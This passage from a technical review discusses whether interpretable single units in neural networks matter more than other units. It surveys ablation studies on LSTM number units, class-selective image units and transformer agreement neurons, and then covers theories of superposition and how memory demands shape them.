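It also shows that a unit can be causally important without being easy to interpret. Unit 23 had by far the most consistent effect in its network, but "tracks the subject's number" would describe it poorly, and someone who didn't know the grammar could easily mistake its activity for noise. The networks had at most 32 units per layer, which may have encouraged this kind of sharing. Removing one unit from such a small layer also does more damage than removing one from a layer of 650.

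Even this network had not learned a general rule for nesting. Lakretz and colleagues tested six kinds of recurrent network, including two with a built-in stack, a memory designed for nested structures. The networks generalised to longer gaps between subject and verb, but none generalised reliably to sentences nested more deeply than those in training.

### Agreement in current models

A transformer's attention heads can copy information from an earlier word directly to the current position, so the network doesn't need to hold a subject's number in one unit across the intervening words. Small feedforward networks sit between the attention layers. Each of their neurons has its own activation function, so the neurons form a privileged basis. Several studies in 2026 looked for grammatical agreement in these neurons or in the residual stream.

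Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used an attribution method to rank feedforward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their contribution to agreement. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when the researchers set all but about 200 of these neurons to their average values, and it lost the preference when they set only those 200 to their averages. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons. The researchers needed about 100 times as many coordinates when they used the outputs of the feedforward networks, where the axes have no special status.

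In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller core in a smaller model, Pythia-1b, tracing most of the agreement signal to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns and about equally weakly to singular nouns and words that aren't nouns, much like the units in many of the Italian LSTMs. The head then carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, some of them favoring the wrong form.

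To measure how much the model relies on this circuit, Yao and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. The average difference was 3.48 in the intact model and 0.76 when they set the circuit's parts to their average values, a drop of 78%. Swapping in the circuit's activity from a sentence with the opposite subject produced 83% of the change that swapping the subject itself would. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and say that the circuit isn't the complete mechanism.

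They also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, using a diffuse set of neurons. The set then shrank while accuracy stayed about the same, and a different attention head took over. Ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model mostly showed the same trend. So the sparse code wasn't necessary for agreement at this scale, since the model did about as well with a more distributed one.

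*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of grammar. It tested seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 English grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon, the researchers used half the pairs to find the 1% of residual-stream units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half.

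Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 when random units were removed. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. These groups are much bigger than the ones in the LSTMs, since one per cent of the units is 870 in Gemma and only 13 in the English LSTM.

The contrast between selected and random units depends on how many units are removed and what replaces their activations. When the researchers removed 5% of units instead of 1%, the losses were 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones. When they removed 1% but set those units to an average activation instead of zero, the losses were 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones.

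Tests of agreement shared many units, especially when they tested the same kind of agreement. Two tests of subject-verb agreement had an average of 40% of their selected units in common, and two tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these boys", had 69%. Between different kinds of agreement the overlap was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Chance would give 1%. In Gemma, Russian agreement shared about 10% of its units with English agreement, and Chinese agreement shared about 2%.

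Some of this sharing may not be specific to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another that changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, close to the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. The researchers did not remove the shared units separately, so it remains untested whether the models need them for more than one kind of agreement.

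## Do interpretable units matter more than other units?

The number units are both easy to describe and important to their network, but two units are too few to tell whether these qualities usually go together. To find out, researchers have to score every unit in a network on how easy it is to describe and how much damage removing it causes, then compare the scores. Most of this work used image classifiers, so the results may not apply to recurrent language models.

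### Class selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two scores in three networks. One was a feedforward network trained on handwritten digits. The other two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. One of these was trained on small photographs in ten classes, and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection. For both, the researchers treated each filter's whole map of outputs as one unit.

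They measured class selectivity as `(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)`, where `μ_max` is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and `μ_rest` is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's test error grew.

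Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had minimal effect. In the ten-class network, the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

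They also found that networks that generalise better depend less on individual units. They trained 200 networks on the ten-class photographs and removed more and more units from each. The five networks that generalised best withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst.

Class selectivity is only one kind of interpretability, though. A unit that detects wheels is easy to describe but has low class selectivity, because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for such features. The famous recurrent units are more like wheel detectors. A quotation cell tracks a property of the context rather than the next character, which is the closest thing to a class in a character-level language model.

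### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure to show what individual units do. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each kind of scene makes up 1/365 of the average, so these two losses together lower it by only 0.1 points.

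For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered the network's accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

Looking only at the worst of 365 classes also favours extreme results. Suppose that removing a unit changes 5% of answers at random, for better as often as for worse. With the 200 test images per class that Zhou and colleagues used, the worst class would typically lose about 5 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for a loss of 23. As a further control, they removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found smaller worst-class losses than for single units.

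*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke, describes a weak relationship between selectivity and the worst-class loss. The correlation had a magnitude of about 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

These results are compatible because selectivity is a better guide to which class a unit affects than to how much the network needs the unit. Zhou and colleagues used selectivity scores to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, and were right for 38% of units in two networks they had not used to fit the predictor.

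### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether the network had to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by penalizing or rewarding the average class selectivity of all units during training.

In one network, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When a stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. A second network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest reward tested.

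The penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units without reducing it overall. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the mixtures with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So most layers did become less selective.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers can do without much of their class selectivity. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, because training under a penalty may lead to a different solution. The result may also depend on the kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

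The effect of removing selective units can also depend on when in training they are removed. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer image network through training. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Removing selective units from these layers did more damage early in training than later, though always less than removing random units. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

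Suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the final network worse, while suppressing it from the fifth pass through the training data made little difference. Some interpretable units may therefore be left over from an early stage of learning. Researchers would need to repeat this experiment on an LSTM to know whether this is true of any of the famous units.

### Ablation curves in translation networks

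The closest evidence from recurrent networks comes from two studies of LSTMs that translate text. An encoder reads the source sentence, and a decoder writes the translation. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained three networks for each pair of languages. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 networks, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English.

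Both groups ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network, on the theory that separately trained networks will develop similar units for important properties. They then set units to zero, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations.

| Study | Units removed | BLEU lost, top-ranked units | BLEU lost, bottom-ranked units |
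| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 50 (2.5%) | 15–20 | 0.5 |
| Bau and colleagues | 50 (10%) | 15–20 | 2–3 |

Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in LSTM language models, where removing top-ranked units worsened predictions much more than removing bottom-ranked ones. Some units in these networks therefore matter far more than others. But the ranking measures how widely networks share a unit, not how interpretable it is. Comparing the top with the bottom also exaggerates how much more the top units matter than a typical unit.

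A second ranking by Dalvi and colleagues comes closer to measuring readability. They trained classifiers to label each word's part of speech or semantic category, then ranked units by their weights in the classifier. Removing the top-ranked units hurt translation less than removing the most widely shared units, but more than removing the least shared. They did not compare this with removing random units, so we can't tell whether the top-ranked units matter more than average.

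Many of the most widely shared units had a simple description. In one English–Spanish network, Bau and colleagues measured how much of each unit's variance was explained by a word's position in the sentence or by the word itself. Of the ten top-ranked units, three mostly tracked position and three mostly tracked the word. Neither property explained more than 30% of the variance in the other four, although those units may track something else.

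Some properties were much more concentrated than others:

| Property | How the translation networks stored it |
| --- | --- |
| Being inside brackets or quotation marks | Often one unit clearly better than the next best |
| Position in the sentence | A small number of units |
| Months of the year | A couple of units |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Several dozen units |
| Identity of the current word | Often spread over many units |

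The rows for months and parts of speech come from Dalvi and colleagues, who counted the units with the largest classifier weights, so they show how decodable these properties are more than whether the network uses those units. Bau and colleagues also tested use, by changing units and checking the translation. Changing the most predictive unit turned a past-tense verb into a present-tense one in 67% of cases. They were less successful with number (37%) and gender (21%), even when they changed five units, perhaps because the networks spread those properties more widely.

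Bau and colleagues also removed directions that combined many units. Removing only five of these lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as removing the 50 top-ranked units. The decoder therefore depends heavily on combinations of units, although some individual units are also important.

Bau and colleagues ablated units by setting them to zero only after the encoder had processed the whole input. Any copies of those units' signals elsewhere in the encoder remained available, as in the deletion tests on the sentiment neuron.

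### Two units that each look unimportant

A numerical example with the duplicated quotation unit described earlier shows how much redundancy can hide. Suppose its two copies, A and B, are both 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside. Where the quotation may close, the network computes a score of `4A + 4B − 2` for a closing mark and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, `1/(1 + e^(−score))`. It predicts a closing mark if the probability is above 50%.

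| Units set to zero | Score inside a quotation | Probability of the correct closing mark | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 99.8% | Correct |
| A | 2 | 88% | Correct |
| B | 2 | 88% | Correct |
| A and B | −2 | 12% | Wrong |

Outside a quotation, the score is always −2, and the network correctly predicts no closing mark. Removing either unit alone therefore leaves accuracy at 100%, and a researcher who tested one unit at a time might conclude that the network doesn't need to track quotations. Removing both makes the network miss every closing mark. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a network of 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs.

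If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, removing one unit raises it by 0.12, and removing both raises it by 2.12. Accuracy doesn't show the smaller increase because it is still at its maximum. It can also miss damage when a network is already guessing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure with room to change, and matched controls on data not used to choose the component.

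An average over all text can hide even the larger loss. If one character in 500 is a closing mark, adding 2.12 to the loss there adds only about 0.004 to the average. When Chien and colleagues removed two groups of units from the English LSTM, each group affected predictions at different positions within a sentence. An average over the sentence would also have hidden this difference.

Other units can also offset the removal of a unit, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied self-repair in four transformers that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer, and other neurons partly counteracted them even before any ablation.

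For example, suppose one neuron adds 6 to the score of the right answer, and a second neuron responds to the first by subtracting 2. Together they raise the score by 4. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 4 rather than 6.

Measurements of a single unit can also be mostly noise. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), researchers ranked neurons by their importance for reasoning, once on each half of the data. The two rankings correlated at only 0.059 for single neurons, but at 0.781 for groups of about 100.

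If importance scores are that noisy, a standard statistical formula implies that even a perfect measure of true importance would correlate at only about 0.33 with scores from all the data. A weak correlation between selectivity and importance could therefore partly reflect noise in the importance scores. But noise can't explain Morcos and colleagues' correlation of −0.428, or the drops of over 30 points when Lakretz and colleagues removed the number units.

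### Choosing what replaces a unit

As the plural unit showed, the damage from an ablation depends partly on what replaces the unit's activity. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it may be an unusual value for the unit. Suppose a unit outputs 0.9 on every character. It carries no information about the text, and setting it to its average, 0.9, changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes every calculation that uses it and may do serious damage.

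The idealised plural unit outputs 0.76 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. If plural and singular subjects are equally common, the options compare as follows.

| Replacement | After a plural subject | After a singular subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Signals a singular subject | No change |
| The average, 0.38 | Signals neither number | Signals neither number |
| Its value from a random sentence | Signals the wrong number half the time | Signals the wrong number half the time |

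Ahmad and colleagues put these ablation methods on one scale, from +1 for the unit's own value, through 0 for the midpoint, to −1 for its value in the opposite case. After a plural subject, zero ablation of this unit is a full reversal (−1), average ablation is a removal (0), and random replacement, or resampling, gives either +1 or −1. Two researchers who both say they removed the unit may therefore have changed it in quite different ways.

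The average has its own problem, since 0.38 is a value that this unit never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate the damage from lost information from the damage caused by pushing activity outside its normal range. They proposed using each neuron's most common value instead. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the transformer Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to these values:

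| Replacement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random or generated text | 17.9–27.0% |

The best replacement value for an ablated unit's activation depends on the network. In the ten-class image network, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average, perhaps because the network's activation function outputs zero for any negative input, so zero is a normal value. The choice matters less in some settings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and average ablation on groups of neurons in language models, and the accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98.

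*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted kind of replacement, which swaps in the neuron's activity from an alternative run of the model. The replacement values are then ones the neuron naturally takes, and the swap should change the answer if the neuron is involved in the task.

### Important units without a clean description

Even a well-designed ablation may show only that a network depends on a unit, not what the unit does. For example, the network may get worse at grammar only because it got worse at everything. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a control that did the same overall damage.

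Kong and colleagues studied three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, focusing on what they call entangled neurons, which produce very different outputs for similar inputs. In each layer, they selected the 1% of neurons whose values before the activation function were furthest from a bell curve, and set only the negative values of those neurons to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this amounts to about 4,600 neurons, which is a small share of the network but still a large number of units.

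This sharply reduced the models' ability to prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. As a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to the least entangled neurons, using enough of them (20% to 50% of each layer) to make general text prediction equally bad. The control left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense, the control raised Llama's error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the entangled neurons.

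Each ablation did more damage to a different ability, so general damage can't explain the loss of grammar. The extra errors were also mainly on words and marks that structure a sentence, such as determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. But Kong and colleagues chose the neurons by the shape of their activity and did not test whether people could describe them individually. Their result shows that researchers can find important neurons without looking for readable ones. Unit 23 of the small LSTM trained on nested agreement is a clearer case of an important unit that is hard to read, because it mixed the grammatical numbers of three nouns.

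Units can therefore have any combination of readability and importance. The table below gives an example of each combination, counting a unit as important if removing it alone clearly hurts performance on some task. Most of the syntax units in the English LSTM are unimportant by this standard, although removing them all together hurt agreement. The sentiment neuron is easy to describe, but it isn't in the table because researchers haven't tested how well its language model predicts text without it. None of the studies of recurrent networks scored every unit on both qualities, so the share of units with each combination is unknown.

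| | Important when removed alone | Not important when removed alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | The singular and plural number units in the English LSTM | Many highly class-selective units in Morcos and colleagues' digit network |
| Not readable | Unit 23 in the nested-agreement LSTM | Most of the syntax units in the English LSTM |

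## Theories of when a property gets its own unit

Ablation can show that a network relies on a unit that tracks grammatical number, but not why training put that information into so few units. Two theories suggest when a property should get its own unit, though the term "superposition" has a different meaning in each. An older theory from psychology predicts that networks that must hold several items at once will have units that each represent one thing. When a network has more features to store than dimensions, a newer theory from interpretability research predicts units that each represent a mix of features.

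### The superposition catastrophe

Suppose a network represents four words as patterns over four units: A is 1100, B is 0011, C is 1010 and D is 0101. To remember A and B together, it adds their patterns and gets 1111. But C and D also add up to 1111, so the memory doesn't show which pair the network read. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe and usually cite a 1986 paper by von der Malsburg. The ambiguity disappears if each word has its own unit, because A and B then give 1100 while C and D give 0011.

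Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) proposed that overcoming the superposition catastrophe is one reason some neurons in the brain respond so selectively. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, they trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over the same units. The network developed units for single letters and single words, and it developed more of these units as more items overlapped in memory.

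Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2006 that a network can manage without such units. Their recurrent network, with 200 hidden units, recalled lists of letters in order, apparently using a distributed code. They accepted that blended patterns are ambiguous, but argued that the network learns which sequences are likely and chooses the most likely reading. For example, if 1111 could stand for either A and B or C and D, but A and B often occur together and C and D never do, it almost certainly means A and B.

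The ambiguity also depends on how many units there are. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) derives how accurately a network can retrieve items from a memory made by summing random patterns. For example, suppose each of 1,000 words has a random pattern of +1s and −1s over 200 units, and the memory is the sum of six of these patterns. We test for a word by multiplying the memory by that word's pattern, unit by unit, and adding up the results. A stored word scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 32, and any other word scores about 0, with a standard deviation of 35. The lowest of the six stored words typically scores about 160 and the highest of the other 994 about 112, so we can usually identify all six.

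This example ignores word order and needs units whose values can grow without limit. The units in the psychologists' models stay between 0 and 1, which makes blending a more serious problem.

### When recall networks developed letter units

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested the two accounts against each other in a follow-up study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* They made 1,000 words by combining 10 opening consonants, 10 vowels and 10 closing consonants. They trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units to repeat either single words or lists of up to nine, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words. Then they tested it on words outside that vocabulary.

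Each hidden unit received a selectivity score for each letter (some "letters", such as "ea", are pairs). The score is the unit's lowest activity across words with the letter minus its highest activity across words without it. The measure is strict because a single exception can make the score negative.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with a score above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
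| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Clean letter units appeared only in the last condition, and appeared again in five repeat runs, with an average of 12.4 units. Bowers and colleagues concluded that each account is right under different conditions. With 30 words, the network could resolve blends by guessing familiar words, as Botvinick and Plaut had proposed, but this made it bad at new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fitted each blend for guessing to work, so the network developed letter units instead.

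Learning lists from the large vocabulary took 15 million training trials, so the researchers tested whether long training on a hard task could by itself explain the letter units. They made the single-word task harder by reducing the hidden layer in steps from 200 units to 10. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, but no unit in any of these networks scored above 0.5.

They also reran three earlier models. The one that had failed on new items had no units above 0.5, while the two that had succeeded had 18 out of 75 and 12 out of 200. But the successful models also received each letter through its own input unit, while the failed one received letters as patterns over several inputs. Separate letter inputs aren't enough to produce clean hidden units, since the single-word networks had such inputs and didn't develop clean units. Separate inputs may still be necessary, and ordinary text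 has no ready-made input for "inside a quotation".

Bowers and colleagues then ablated the 33 units that scored above 0.1 in either direction. Four of these responded to every letter except one, and the researchers did not count them as letter units. Removing one of the other 29 made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words that contained that unit's letter and on almost no others.

The most selective units were not the most important, though. Removing one unit for "i" with a selectivity score of 0.42 caused failure on every word with an "i", while removing another with a score of 0.99 caused no failures. The published figures for the 29 units give a correlation of −0.23 between selectivity and damage, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few units. Some removals may have been harmless because other units duplicated the one removed, but removing the only unit for "x" was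 also harmless, so the network must have stored that letter in a distributed form as well.

### Other influences on selectivity

A later doctoral thesis from the same university, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), gives evidence against the theory. It reports that increasing the potential for the superposition catastrophe did not produce more highly selective units. Selectivity depended more on how systematically inputs mapped to outputs. The catastrophe may therefore encourage selective units in some recall tasks without being a general cause of them.

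Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, looked for other conditions that favour local units. Their networks sorted artificial 500-bit patterns into ten classes, and the patterns in each class shared a block of bits. They counted a hidden unit as local if its activity for every member of a class was clearly separated from its activity for all other patterns. Usually between 0% and 10% of hidden units qualified, even though the networks processed one pattern at a time, so the superposition catastrophe could not arise.

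As the researchers corrupted more of the shared block, the number of local units fell, reaching zero when they had switched off about 40% of the block's bits. Dropout, which silences random units during training, increased the number of local units at high rates. The average was 18 without dropout and 74 when 90% of units were silenced at each step.

Giving each class its own output unit greatly reduced the number of local hidden units. Gale and colleagues inferred from this that such units are very unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep network. Their inference fits recurrent language models poorly. These models have a separate output for each possible next symbol, yet Lakretz and colleagues found their number units in the layer that feeds directly into those outputs.

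A network can also keep items apart without giving any of them its own unit. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks trained to report the angles of two lines shown one after the other. The networks stored the angles in orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other). Individual units changed their preferred angle over time, so a unit's response at one moment didn't show that it had a fixed role.

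### Storing two features in one unit

Superposition has a second meaning in the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, where a network has fewer dimensions than features to represent. This shortage arises even if only one feature is active at a time, whereas the superposition catastrophe arises only when a network holds several patterns at once.

The model compresses a list of feature values `x` into a smaller hidden vector `h = Wx`, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

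`x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)`

Each column of `W` is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying the hidden vector by `Wᵀ` gives its dot product with each of these directions. The model then adds a constant from `b` to each dot product, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts `W` and `b` to reduce the squared difference between `x'` and `x`.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one unit. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The first adds 1 to the unit and the second subtracts 1, with `b` at zero.

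| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Hidden unit | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The code fails only when both features are active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in 0.25% of cases. If the network used the unit for one feature and always output 0 for the other, it would fail in 5% of cases. Sharing the unit therefore causes far fewer failures, although it makes the unit polysemantic.

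With three features and two units, the feature directions can point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, so ReLU removes them and the reconstruction is exact. If one direction lies along the first unit, that unit's activation rises for one feature and falls for the other two. When all three features are active together, they cancel out, and the units have the same activations as when no feature is active.

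These results depend on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout of the shared unit can account for only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. An LSTM has no ReLU, but its gates can act as thresholds, so the benefit of sharing would depend on whether the network reads a unit through its gates or directly through the output weights.

### What changes if a feature has to be remembered

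A feature that is active 5% of the time is rare in the toy model, but in a recurrent network, a feature that rarely starts can still be active most of the time because the network has to keep it in memory. The following extension of the two-feature case is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of starting at each step, and the network then has to hold it for 20 steps. The feature is inactive only if it hasn't started in any of the last 20 steps, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it is active 64% of the time.

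| | Lasts one step | Held for 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each feature is active | 5% | 64% |
| Both are active and cancel out | 0.25% | 41% |
| Average squared error if they share a unit | 0.005 | 0.82 |
| Average squared error if one is dropped and replaced by its average | 0.048 | 0.23 |

Sharing a unit is about ten times better than dropping a feature when features last one step, but more than three times worse when they are held for 20 steps. Rescaling the shared unit and adjusting the bias would lower the 20-step error to 0.23, which only matches dropping a feature. A second unit would remove the error entirely, an improvement about 46 times as large as in the one-step case.

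A mathematical result supports the same conclusion under different assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues in which the best way to share dimensions depends on each feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare extremes. Features of intermediate importance may share dimensions if the kurtosis is above 3, but if it is below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis below 3 when it is on between about 21% and 79% of the time. If such a feature has a 5% chance of starting at each step, it falls in this range when it is held for 5 to 30 steps.

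Memory also increases how many features are active at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved that a reconstruction like the toy model's can identify the active features if their number stays below a limit. With `d` units and `n` features, that limit is of order `√d` if the reconstruction must work for every combination of features, and of order `d/log n` if it must work for only nearly all random combinations.

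If a layer of 650 units has 2,000 features, each with a 0.1% chance of starting at each step, about 2 are active at a time when features last one step and about 40 when they last 20 steps. The two limits are roughly 25 and 86, ignoring constant factors, so longer memory can move a network from well below both limits to between them.

### Does this explain the quotation and number units?

Quotations and grammatical number both fit the illustration. Quotation marks are rare, but a quotation can last for hundreds of characters. A network that predicts verbs needs to remember the subject's number for much of almost every sentence. Word ends also fit, because they occur every few characters even if the network doesn't remember them.

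However, the argument predicts only that such a property gets its own dimension, which could lie along any direction in the hidden state space. Something else has to align that dimension with a single unit. In an LSTM, the gates may do this, because they make units that mix several properties harder to maintain.

Some of the evidence also fits the toy model badly. Almost none of the long-timescale units that Chien and colleagues mapped have a known function. In the small network trained on nested clauses, unit 23 stored the grammatical number of three nouns at different scales, even though the network had to hold all three at once. The toy model has no such code because it reads each feature along a single fixed direction.

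The closest experimental test is in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* by Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a delay of `k` steps. To do this, a network's state must record what each recent input was and how old it is. An input therefore takes up a different direction at each age, `k + 1` in total.

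In one experiment, networks with two hidden units received five features, labelled A to E in decreasing order of importance.

| Delay | Features the network represented |
| --- | --- |
| 0 steps | A, B, C, D and E |
| 1 step | A, B and C |
| 2 steps | A and B |
| 3 steps | A |
| 5 steps | A |

Sharma and colleagues call this strategy "all-or-none" because the network either kept a feature for the whole delay or didn't represent it. This supports the part of the illustration in which longer memory makes dropping features worthwhile. It doesn't support the prediction of clean units, because with a delay of five steps the network packed six ages of feature A into two units, so its memory was still in superposition. The researchers expect memory to make superposition worse in general.

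The difference may come from the task. A quotation unit can hold the same value until the quotation closes, because the task doesn't require tracking exactly how long ago it opened. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with unpredictable delays held steady activity instead of moving through a sequence of states. Quotations and subjects have unpredictable lengths too, so they are probably closer to that case.

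Their theory also assumes that inputs are rare and independent over time, which is a strong assumption for text. A better test of the illustration would be to train LSTMs on artificial text in which properties start equally often but last for different lengths of time. If the argument is right, longer-lasting properties should be more likely to have their own dimension, and the gates should determine how often that dimension lines up with a unit.

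### Mixed units despite spare capacity

A unit can be mixed without superposition in the toy model's sense. The simplest case is the earlier example of `u + v` and `u − v`, where the features have separate directions that don't line up with the units.

Redundancy can also make units hard to interpret. If a network has several copies of a signal, some may be mixed with other signals without much effect on its predictions, so training does little to separate any one copy from those other signals.

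Two features can also come to share a unit by chance at the start of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can give two features an early advantage in the same unit. For example, if each of 50 features starts out strongest in a random one of 1,300 units, we should expect about one pair to land in the same unit, even though there are 26 units per feature. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then preserve this arrangement. However, heavy dropout made units cleaner in Gale and colleagues' networks, so training noise doesn't have a consistent effect.

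Some tasks may favour units that mix properties. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) gave recurrent networks a series of noisy measurements of a hidden point. The networks had to report simultaneously which side of each of many random lines the point was on. Vafidis and colleagues proved that if a network gives the best possible answers, and there are at least as many lines as coordinates, its state must contain an estimate of the point. With standard output functions, a linear decoder can approximately recover the coordinates. With many more lines than coordinates, the directions that represent the coordinates in the network's state also become nearly orthogonal.

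In their trained networks, the coordinates had clean directions, but the individual units were "sparse and mixed". The privileged basis created by the ReLU units wasn't enough to give each coordinate its own unit, possibly because each question depended on a mixture of the coordinates. A unit that helps answer such a question may be more useful to the network than one that tracks a single coordinate.

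### Comparing units with other directions

Researchers can test whether units are special by comparing them with random directions in the same space. The results so far come mainly from networks that aren't recurrent, and they depend on the measure used. Judges found random directions in BERT as easy to interpret as its neurons. In image classifiers, however, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction. Units can therefore have a special role in the computation even if they don't look more meaningful than other directions.

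There is some evidence that the useful directions in recurrent networks don't line up with individual units. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) constructs a new set of axes from the variables that a network has to remember. These axes reveal what it calls "hidden neurons", which help store and combine the variables. They don't correspond to the network's actual units, so a search restricted to those units could miss them.

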